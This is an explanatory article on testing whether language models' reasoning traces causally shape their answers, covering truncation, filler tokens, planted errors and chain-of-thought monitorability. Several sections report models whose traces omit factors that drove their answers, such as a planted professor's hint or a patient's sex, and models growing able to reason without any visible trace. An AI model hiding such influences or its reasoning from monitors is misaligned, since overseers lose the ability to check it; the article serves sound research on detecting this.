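# Measuring the information in reasoning traces by resampling and causal intervention

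## What it means for written reasoning to cause an answer

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many of them write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question, and researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. At first, models produced it mainly when a user asked for step-by-step work. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long traces by default, and these models solve many problems that they would get wrong if they had to answer immediately.

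A trace reads like an account of how the model reached its answer. Experiments test whether it is one by changing the trace or the model and checking whether the answer changes. Systematic work of this kind began with *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Safety researchers care about the result because, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a monitor that reads traces might catch an intention to misbehave. Many other researchers rely on traces too. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation.

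### From question to trace to answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one, and that token joins the text the model reads at the next step. Take a question Q, a trace C made of tokens c₁ to cₙ, and an answer A. Leaving aside any instruction that comes with the question, *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives the process as:

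p(C | Q) = p(c₁ | Q) × p(c₂ | Q, c₁) × … × p(cₙ | Q, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

p(A, C | Q) = p(C | Q) × p(A | Q, C)

The last factor matters most here because the model computes the answer from the question and the trace together. The trace is therefore both a message to the reader and an input to the model's later computation. The formula does not require a sentence's influence on the answer to match its importance to a reader, so a sentence that seems decisive may have no influence, and an unremarkable one may have a lot.

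The second role matters because nearly all leading models are transformers, which compute each token by passing results up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as text, when a token produced at the top of the stack is fed back in at the bottom. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the trace, which then serves as working memory. How long the series must be depends on the model and the task, and a question that the model can answer in one pass through the layers needs no trace.

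The question, trace and answer can be drawn as three points in a graph. One arrow runs from the question to the trace and another from the trace to the answer. A third runs directly from the question to the answer, because a model writing its answer can still draw on every earlier token, including those of the question. The architecture permits all three arrows, but which of them carry any influence depends on the model and the task.

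Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, describe four possible causal structures linking the prompt, the trace and the answer. In a "causal chain", the prompt affects the answer only through the trace. In a "common cause" structure, the prompt affects both the trace and the answer, but the trace does not affect the answer. In "full connection", the prompt affects the answer both directly and through the trace. In "isolation", the answer responds neither to the trace nor to changes in the surrounding instructions. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies the same scheme to reasoning models.

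Telling these structures apart requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of the system and seeing what else changes. The order of writing is not enough, because under a common cause the trace still comes first, makes sense and agrees with the answer, since both have the same origin. This is called post-hoc reasoning. The model has in effect already settled on the answer, and the text does not change it.

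Bao and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model. When adding long numbers, it scored 78.2% with its own traces and 76.4% after the researchers put random digits into them. When they left the trace alone and added a wrong suggestion to the prompt ("I think the correct answer is…"), the score fell to 22.8%. On grade-school word problems, random digits in the trace lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the wrong suggestion made no difference. Apparently, the model's answers didn't depend on its trace in the addition task but depended on it almost completely in the word problems. These conclusions rest on significance tests, so an effect that seems absent may only be weak.

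### Direct and indirect effects

The mathematics for splitting an effect between two routes comes from statistics. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) uses the example of a drug that treats a disease but gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. The total effect of the drug is the change in recovery when doctors give it and let everything else follow. The natural direct effect is the change when doctors give the drug but hold each patient's aspirin at whatever that patient would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the change when doctors withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin that patient would have taken with it.

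For a reasoning trace, the question corresponds to the drug, the trace to the aspirin and the answer to recovery. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two questions. One asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and its trace contrasts a sea god with a god of fire. The other asks about Neptune, and its trace notes that both are gods of the sea. Keeping the Vulcan question but supplying the Neptune trace measures the indirect effect, while keeping the Vulcan trace but changing the question measures the direct effect. On grade-school word problems, swapping the trace lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points, and swapping the question lowered it by one. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 21 points when the trace was swapped and 30 when the question was, so more of the question's influence bypassed the trace than in ChatGPT.

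The same idea works for a hint slipped into the prompt. Let x be a question and xₕ the same question with a hint in favour of some option. Let c and cₕ be the traces that the model writes for each, and let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted option given question x and trace c. Averaged over questions, and in the notation of Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, slightly simplified:

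- total effect = p(xₕ, cₕ) − p(x, c)
- natural direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)
- natural indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but Pearl shows that in general they need not. Suppose a drug works only when taken with aspirin, aspirin alone does nothing, and a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug cures this patient, so the total effect is as large as it can be. But the direct effect is zero because the drug fails without aspirin, and the indirect effect is zero because aspirin fails without the drug. Language models are far from linear, and a model might use a biased trace only when the hint is also present. Measuring the direct and indirect effects would then miss the influence.

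Natural effects are much easier to measure in models than in patients. Measuring them requires testing the same individual under both conditions, which Pearl points out is rarely feasible with people. With a model, the experimenter can pair any question with any trace and run the pair as often as the budget allows.

After an edit, the model has to continue a trace it might never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) calls replacement text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding part of the trace, and off-policy if not, as with a handwritten sentence or one from a different context. A model may override off-policy text simply because it does not fit, so an unchanged answer after such an edit is fairly weak evidence that the trace does not matter.

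### Dependence, truth and usefulness to a reader

Experiments on reasoning traces often conflate three questions: whether the answer depends on the trace, whether the trace accurately describes how the model reached the answer, and whether a reader can use the trace to predict what the model will do.

An answer causally depends on a trace when a different trace would have changed the answer or made it more or less likely. Barez and colleagues treat this dependence as only one part of faithfulness. They also require that the stated steps matter to the conclusion and that the reasoning disclose all the critical causes. They add soundness, meaning proper standards of inference, but do not strictly require it, because a model may actually have reasoned badly. They also do not expect a trace to report every internal operation. Lanham and colleagues, by contrast, allow that post-hoc reasoning might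 still be accurate, much as a person can honestly explain a decision they have already made.

An experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that an answer can depend on a reasoning trace that is not faithful. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain option, which was wrong. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that option by at least ten percentage points, and for each they picked a trace that ended in the professor's choice without mentioning the professor. Then they moved the opening sentences of each trace to a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model chose the wrong option. Since the new prompt had no hint, this increase must have come from the moved text, so the answer depended on the trace even though the trace never mentioned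 the hint that had shaped it.

Zaman and Srivastava would object to the word "unfaithful" here. They argue that any short text has to leave out most of a large distributed computation, and that an omission only makes the text incomplete. That is a fair point about minor factors, but it seems less convincing when the missing factor helped decide the outcome. Someone reading one of these 40 traces would expect the model to pick the same option without the professor, but it did so noticeably less often.

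Whether a reader can learn anything from a trace is a separate question, because it depends partly on the reader. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked models to find security flaws in code. Disturbing an internal signal associated with one of the stated reasoning steps changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random disturbances, which is modest evidence that the step influenced the verdict. They then gave a jury of three language models the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. The jury graded 42% of the analyses correctly, whereas always giving the most common grade would have been right for 53%. Conversely, a reader can predict the answer perfectly from a trace that has the conclusion in its first line and invented reasons after it.

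Even when a model needs a trace to answer correctly, the trace can omit a factor that influenced the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied difficult medical diagnoses that the model had less than a 1% chance of getting right without writing first, so post-hoc reasoning cannot explain its correct answers. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of those answers, but the model almost never acknowledged this influence in its traces. A trace may be necessary for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, while another factor affects the answer separately.

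A useful trace also doesn't have to be meaningful. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models on traces swapped between problems, so that the text had nothing to do with the question. These models did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and often better. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models trained on swapped traces fell sharply behind in accuracy as problems required more operations, so irrelevant text may be enough when a problem requires few.

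### Measuring the effect of a single step

A reasoning step is necessary to the extent that replacing it with a corrupted step and letting the model continue from there would turn a right answer wrong. It is sufficient to the extent that adding it to reasoning that ended in a wrong answer would produce the right one.

These definitions adapt those of Yu, Wang and colleagues, who apply sufficiency to whole chains and necessity to single steps in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). When they removed the steps that scored low on necessity, traces for grade-school problems shrank from about eight steps to two, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The procedure uses the known answer, so the accuracy gain should be given little weight. The reduction in steps is more interesting because it suggests that much of what models write is dispensable.

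Right and wrong are a coarse scale, though, and on many questions a model spreads its answers over several options. A common way to compare two such spreads is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. For distributions P and Q it is the sum, over all answers a, of P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)). Suppose a model splits its answers 50/50 between two options without a certain sentence and 90/10 with it. Then:

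0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The order of the comparison matters, because starting from the 90/10 split gives 0.37 instead. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses the first order, "without" compared to "with". The number measures how far the answers moved but not whether they improved, so a sentence that moves the split to 10/90 also scores 0.51.

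Nobody can calculate these distributions exactly, since that would mean adding up the probabilities of every trace the model might write. Experimenters instead estimate them from rollouts, which are complete continuations sampled from a chosen point to the final answer. Generating many rollouts from the same point is called resampling. A single rollout gives little information about the probabilities of different answers. Always taking the most likely token does not help either, because the top answer could stay the same while its probability rises from 55% to 95%. An estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with ten rollouts and 5 with a hundred. Bogdan and colleagues use 100 rollouts for each condition. Their traces average 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in a trace of average length takes about 14,000 rollouts. Even then, the result describes a tendency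 and, as Bürger and colleagues note, cannot establish whether a given factor influenced any one response.

An experimenter can intervene on:

- the length of the text, by cutting the trace short or leaving it out
- its content, by planting an error or replacing a step
- its wording, by paraphrasing it while keeping the meaning
- its continuation, by stopping at a sentence and letting the model write on from there many times
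- the activations, the internal values that the model computes as it reads and writes, by overwriting some of them or blocking its access to a sentence
- the weights, the parameters that training has fixed, by altering them so that the model loses a particular step

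## Cutting the reasoning short or taking it away

Lanham and colleagues developed a simple procedure, called early answering, to test whether an answer depends on a trace. They stop the model partway and make it answer with what it has written so far. If the model gives the same answer as it would have after the full trace, it did not need the rest of the trace to reach that answer.

### Early answering

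The researchers tested a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had developed and fine-tuned to act as a helpful assistant. For each multiple-choice question, the model wrote out its reasoning after the words "Let's think step by step". The researchers then asked for the single most likely answer in a follow-up message and recorded the probability that the model gave to each option. They collected 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is very short by today's standards.

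One of the questions says that 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians own at least four? The first two sentences of the model's trace restate these facts. The third multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and the fourth names the matching option. Early answering then works as follows:

1. Cut the trace after each sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all. A four-sentence trace gives five versions, including the complete one.
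2. Put each version in place of the original trace and ask for the answer.
3. Note whether the answer matches the one that followed the complete trace.
4. Repeat this for all traces and questions, and plot the share of matches against the fraction of the trace that was left.

The resulting curve always ends at 100%, since the complete trace matches itself. If it also starts close to 100%, the model would have given mostly the same answers without writing any reasoning. Lanham and colleagues summarise the curve by the area between it and the 100% line, which they call the area over the curve. A larger area means more answers changed as the trace went on. They calculate this area for each trace length and average the results, giving more weight to common lengths.

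Suppose that four-sentence traces match 40% of the time with no sentences, then 50%, 60%, 90% and finally 100%. The gaps below the top line are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If straight lines join the points, the area is:

¼ × (0.6/2 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0/2) = 0.325

A curve that stayed at about 63% until the last sentence and then jumped to 100% would have nearly the same area. Readers therefore need the curve as well as the number to see when the answers settled. The number also cannot normally reach 1, because even a guess sometimes matches. With five equally likely options, a model that guessed until the last of four sentences would score about 0.7.

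Even the full curve does not show which sentences the model needed to reach its answer. In the TV example, a model that cannot do the multiplication in one pass would guess after the first and second sentences and get the answer right only after the third, so the curve would stay flat and then jump. The first two sentences are probably unnecessary here, since they only repeat the question. But in a problem where each step uses the result of the one before, the curve could have the same shape even though every step is necessary, because an early step may not change the forced answer until a later step uses it.

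The jump at the end also needs careful interpretation because, as Lanham and colleagues note, the model almost always states its answer in the last steps of the trace. Once the answer is there, the model only has to copy it, so a match at that point gives no information about how the model found the answer.

### What the first results looked like

The eight tasks differed widely:

| Task | Type of question | Area over the curve | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
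|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
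| ARC Challenge | harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | easier grade-school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on the three science tasks with the lowest rates. AQuA answers given before the last two steps also rarely matched the final answer, so most of the model's algebra answers seem to have formed late in the trace.

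Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between a task's area and how much the trace improved accuracy on it. LogiQA has the second-largest area, although traces raised accuracy there by only one percentage point. On HellaSwag, traces lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet its area is larger than those of four tasks where they helped.

On AQuA, accuracy rose by 15 points while more than 60% of the answers changed, so changes to at least 45% of the answers must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out. A trace can therefore strongly influence the answer without improving it. Lanham and colleagues conclude that reasoning may be faithful even when it does not help. The model may instead have been so unsure on these questions that almost any text would have changed its answer, and early answering alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

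At the other end of the table, high accuracy limits how large the area can be. If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without a trace, the two answers must agree on at least 92% of questions, whatever role the trace plays. ARC Easy could therefore hardly have produced a large area. This limit does not fully explain the result for OpenBookQA. Accuracies of 82% and 84% would have allowed up to 34% of the answers to change, but fewer than 10% did. The model was wrong without a trace on 18% of these questions, so on at least 8% of all questions it must have given the same wrong answer after writing out its reasoning. These repeated wrong answers are better evidence of post-hoc reasoning than matching answers on questions the model finds easy.

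A match shows that the model could reach the answer without the missing text, but the model may still use that text when it is there. In all eight tasks, planting a mistake in the trace produced a larger area than cutting the trace short, which fits with the model sometimes using text it did not need.

### Larger models and "disguised accuracy"

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes from one family. To save computing time, they measured only the first point of the curve, how often the answer is the same with the full trace and with none. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On six tasks, the 13-billion model changed its answer more often than any other size. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from writing out their reasoning.

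Lanham and colleagues repeated the comparison on addition problems, varying the difficulty by having the model add between 2 and 16 numbers. Larger models changed their answers less, and models of any given size changed theirs less on easier sums. They suggest that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy tasks.

Oliver Bentham, Nathan Stringham and Ana Marasović objected to this reading in a 2024 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They repeated the size comparison with three other families of models and, under certain conditions, found the same pattern. But they argued that an answer can stay the same for two unrelated reasons: a capable model may be able to answer without the trace, or a weak model may tend to choose the option in a certain position, such as the first, whatever the question is. A model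 that always picks option A would give the same answer with and without a trace, so all its reasoning would count as post-hoc under the test.

They therefore adjusted the score for each model's bias towards particular options, based on how consistent its answers stayed when the order of the options changed. After this adjustment, the small models looked much less unfaithful. The adjusted score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), so accuracy alone could account for about three quarters of the variation in a score meant to measure faithfulness.

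The adjustment removes the effect of favouring certain positions, but not the larger effect of the model's ability to answer the question. It also needs a list of options to reorder. The addition problems had no such list, so a preference for one position cannot explain the trend there, but the model's ability easily can.

The strength of the objection depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If it is causal dependence, the correlation with accuracy is not necessarily an error, because more capable models can solve more problems immediately, without needing the trace. If it is faithfulness, the objection seems right, because a capable model might describe its method accurately and still score badly just because it didn't need the trace.

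One way to avoid this problem is to test only questions that the model cannot answer without a trace, as Bürger and colleagues did with medical diagnoses. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the results apply only to hard questions. Two models of different ability will also fail on different questions without a trace, so they will be tested on different sets.

### Replacing the reasoning with dots

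Removing the trace removes both its content and the computation that the model does while processing it. Later tokens can use values computed at earlier ones, so a long trace lets the model do more computation regardless of what the text means. If traces help mainly because of this extra computation, the visible steps could be little more than filler, with the useful work happening in the model's internal activations without appearing in the text.

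Lanham and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone explains why traces help. They replaced the trace with filler tokens, each a space and three dots, and varied the length from zero to that of the longest of the 100 traces for that question. Accuracy did not improve on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. They concluded that extra computation alone does not explain the benefit.

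This conclusion was reasonable for that model, but narrow. As the researchers point out, the slight drop may have occurred because long rows of dots are rare in training data. A model that can't use dots might still do hidden work while writing ordinary sentences. Even in principle, dots allow more parallel calculations but not a longer series of dependent steps, because the text that returns to the bottom layer is always the same.

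Later work showed that transformers can learn to use meaningless filler tokens for hidden computation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on artificial problems, such as deciding whether any three entries in a list add up to zero. The models solved problems when rows of dots preceded the answer that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. This task suits filler because a model can check many combinations in parallel. But the models learned to use the dots only with very specific training, which included worked examples whose steps could run in parallel.

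Newer general-purpose models seem to have gained some of this ability without such training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems immediately, with or without filler, such as a sequence of numbers, before the answer. The filler raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. The gain is modest, but it means the null result of 2023 no longer holds for models in general. When a newer model does better with a trace than without one, some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens rather than their content.

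### Filler as a control for truncation

Filler can also help to check truncation. Truncation forces the model to answer at a point where it would normally have continued reasoning. The answer may change because the model lacks the missing reasoning, or because the interruption itself changes how it answers.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, separated these two effects in a task where the difference was large. A model reads part of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is appropriate at only about 13% of decision points. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can run with its reasoning switched on or off.

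With reasoning off, the model spoke almost all the time, including in 98.9% of cases where it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, that figure fell to 23.2%, but the model missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. The two modes amount to different policies, so anything that pushes the model from one towards the other will change many decisions, regardless of the reasoning's content.

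When Mendi and Bent cut the traces short, many decisions changed. Even more changed when they replaced the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Much of the effect of truncation therefore came from disturbing the format, which pushed the model back towards speaking all the time. This makes the changes weaker evidence that the decisions depended on the reasoning than the usual logic would suggest.

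To measure the effect of the content, they compared traces cut off halfway with the filler version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filler changes 40% of decisions and a half-trace changes 30%. The words in the first half then have an effect of ten percentage points back towards the original decisions, but going by the raw truncation score, the effect of the reasoning would have been 30 points. In the actual experiment, the first half of the trace moved decisions back towards those made with full reasoning by a modest but statistically reliable amount. The content therefore mattered, though less than plain truncation had suggested.

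The mistake matters if developers train on the uncorrected score. Mendi and Bent gave one version of the model a reward for correct decisions, with a 30% bonus whenever its full reasoning led to a different decision from its truncated reasoning. The bonus, which should have encouraged the model to rely on what it wrote, produced no measurable increase in that reliance. Results differed less between the two types of reward than between repeated training runs with the same reward. Mendi and Bent suggest that a model can earn such a bonus by depending on the presence of some reasoning text, without depending more on its content.

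Measuring the probability of the model's decision, rather than whether the decision changed, did not help here. A probability can move before the decision does, but the model gave its decision a probability close to one whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted.

In the same study, Mendi and Bent trained simple classifiers to predict the model's decision from its internal values at different points in the trace. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.64 and 0.68 three quarters of the way through, about the same as one that saw only the text of the conversation. At the end of the trace, the score was 0.976. A model interrupted halfway had apparently not decided yet, so its forced answer was a new decision, not an early look at the one it would have made. The jump may partly reflect the classifiers detecting a conclusion the model had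 just written down. The result also comes from one small model and 196 examples, so other models may decide much earlier.

It is unclear how far the format effect extends to other tasks. It is unusually likely to appear when the model chooses between speaking and staying silent, because the model has a strong default when it does not reason. Multiple-choice science questions may have no comparable default. But the control is easy to run, and without it a high truncation score is hard to interpret.

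### What models can now do without a trace

No-trace accuracy is how often a model is right when it has to answer immediately. It used to be mainly a baseline for experiments like these, but it now matters in its own right because it identifies the problems a model can solve without leaving anything for a monitor to read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

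The institute used mathematics problems to measure how much models can do without writing out any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier solved problems that would take them about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people. They do not mean that the model carried out 40 minutes' worth of human steps internally, since it may know shortcuts or recognise a type of problem that a student would have to work out.

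*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by a second group of researchers, reached a similar but less certain result. The group ran Astra on *Think Fast*, its own collection of tasks for measuring what models can do without a trace. The paper estimates Astra's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It puts this between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few hard ones to show where its ability ends. The paper also cites AISI's estimate for mathematics as 30 minutes, not 40, though either figure would be a large increase over 6.

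The increase came much sooner than the researchers had expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would be 30 minutes at the end of the decade. Astra came out around the beginning of September 2026.

The kinds of task on which Astra improved may matter more than the minutes. It did much better than earlier models on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a chain of lookups in which each item leads to the next. A model should need a written trace most on these tasks. Models must still write out a long enough chain of dependent steps, but the chains they can complete without writing are evidently getting longer.

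One explanation is better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The standard measure of progress at this stage is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token))

Here p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing models from different developers.

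Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining tend to reason better without a trace, and that some changes in architecture also improve this ability. They call no-trace ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but still expect monitoring through traces to become harder as models improve. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also collects evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and no-trace ability. The correlation alone does not show that lower perplexity causes better no-trace reasoning, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger. If the link is causal, developers cannot easily avoid the problem, since lowering perplexity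 is the main goal of pretraining.

The role of architecture is more disputed. Shortly before Astra's release, the news outlet The Information reported that it was a looped transformer, a design that sends its internal values through the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping would allow more dependent steps without text in between. 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, depth alone seems unlikely to explain an increase from 6 minutes of student time to 30 or 40, although student time does not convert neatly into layers.

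The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that looping causes Astra's shorter traces. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), he argues that stronger models need less written reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. That is plausible for the length of traces, but it doesn't explain why Astra does so well with no trace at all.

Whatever the cause, most of the questions that Lanham and colleagues used would be a poor test of a model like Astra, which could probably answer them before writing a word. Its answer would then be the same wherever the trace was cut, and the area over the curve would be close to zero even if the trace were accurate. To learn anything from cutting a trace short, experimenters now need problems the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and they have to find such problems again for each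 new model.

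## Planting errors in the reasoning

Unlike truncation, planting an error tests whether a step affects the answer while the step is still in the trace. The experimenter alters one step and keeps everything before it, but usually has to remove the original later steps because they still contain the correct values and often the answer.

From there the test can end in two ways. The experimenter can demand an answer immediately after the altered step, or let the model continue reasoning and answer when it is done. Let s₁ to sₖ₋₁ be the steps before the alteration, s′ₖ the altered step, and R whatever the model writes next. For a question Q, the probability of an answer A is:

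- forced answer: p(A | Q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, s′ₖ)
- continuation: Σ p(R | Q, s₁, …, s′ₖ) × p(A | Q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, R), summed over every possible R

A forced answer measures the influence of the altered step at that moment, because the model has no room to write a correction. If the model continues reasoning instead, it can redo the calculation, point out the error or build on it. Either method can show a larger effect than the other. When the error is in the last calculation, a forced answer may repeat it, while a model that continues may check the result and recover. When the error is in the first step of a long problem, a forced answer may not change, but the final answer may be wrong after ten more steps build on the error.

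### A wrong number in the television problem

Lanham and colleagues had a separate language model write a mistaken version of one sentence in the reasoning, replaced the original sentence with it, and let the tested model continue from there. They then asked for the answer in a follow-up message, as in early answering.

In the question about the Huhulians, the original trace calculates 24% of 30% and gets 7.2%, which is option D. The planted error changes the 24% to 20%. The model then calculates 20% of 30%, gets 6%, and chooses option C, 4.67%, because 6% is not one of the options. It uses the planted number even though the question, still in its context, gives 24%.

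The model's final choice doesn't match the explanation Lanham and colleagues give for it. They say that the model often picks the option closest to its own result, and they offer this case as an example. But the model's result was 6%, which is slightly closer to 7.2% than to the 4.67% it chose. If it had picked the closest option, it would have answered D, and the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the mistake. A short list of options can therefore hide an answer's dependence on the reasoning.

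The researchers scored the results by area over the curve, as before. The area was 0.52 for AQuA, the algebra problems, and 0.31 for LogiQA. HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA fell between 0.23 and 0.15, ARC Challenge scored 0.11 and ARC Easy 0.07. The tasks rank in almost the same order as they did for early answering. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on its trace for tasks it can't do well without one.

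The scores are rough for two reasons. First, the researchers judged that at least 80% of the planted sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth may not have tested anything, which would make the scores too low. Second, the model samples the rest of the trace afresh, and two samples from the same point can end in different answers without any mistake. Because the score compares the new answer with the original one rather than with a second continuation of the intact text, part of even a low score may be ordinary variation.

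### How dependence changes with difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, directly tested whether reliance on the trace grows as tasks get harder for the model. In their method, continuation-based causal testing, they take the answer from the model's continuation, because a separate follow-up question might prompt the model to solve the problem again from the start. But the model can still do that while it continues, since it can still see the question.

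They tested Google's Gemma-2-9B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles). They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, then altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. In the word problems, they changed a number or swapped an operator. In the other two datasets, they inserted one of five kinds of statement, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer or a denial of a stated fact.

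A language model then sorted the continuations by whether the tested model had ignored the error, explicitly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. The table shows the share that followed the error, with the tested model's normal accuracy on the task in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
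| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, the less accurate the model was on a task, the more often it followed the error. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where every subject uses the same format and the same five alterations. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in "global facts". Jia and Mu regard the comparison within MMLU as their cleanest evidence. This is reasonable, because GSM8K was the only task with altered numbers, which weakens the comparison between whole tasks.

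To fix that, they planted false statements in GSM8K and altered numbers in some of the harder tasks. Gemma followed 6.5% of the false statements in GSM8K, not much more than the 3.9% for altered numbers. On BBH's multi-step arithmetic it followed 64.5% of the altered numbers, 16 times the rate for altered numbers in GSM8K. Adding one to a number had nearly the same effect as doubling it.

The kind of error mattered a great deal in multi-step arithmetic, where Gemma followed 64.5% of the altered numbers but only 18.6% of the false statements. A regression over all 28,584 Gemma continuations attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. Those percentages overstate the dominance of difficulty because they divide up only the variation that the regression explains and average over a very uneven mix of examples.

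Errors planted early led to wrong answers more often than errors planted late, 33.5% of the time at the first position and 22.5% at the last. This is partly because an early error has more steps left to affect.

The exact rates should be treated as approximate for other reasons too. Two people labelled a sample of 500 Gemma continuations by hand and found that the automatic scoring had marked some correct BBH answers as wrong. In the randomly chosen part of that sample, their labels put the share of followed errors at 24% for BBH, compared with 44% under the original labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the tasks keep the same order but the gap is smaller. Selecting only correct answers also matters more on hard tasks, because these will include more questions that the model only just got right. Almost any disturbance might make the model get such questions wrong.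 A harmless edit to the same step would show how much of the effect comes from the error.

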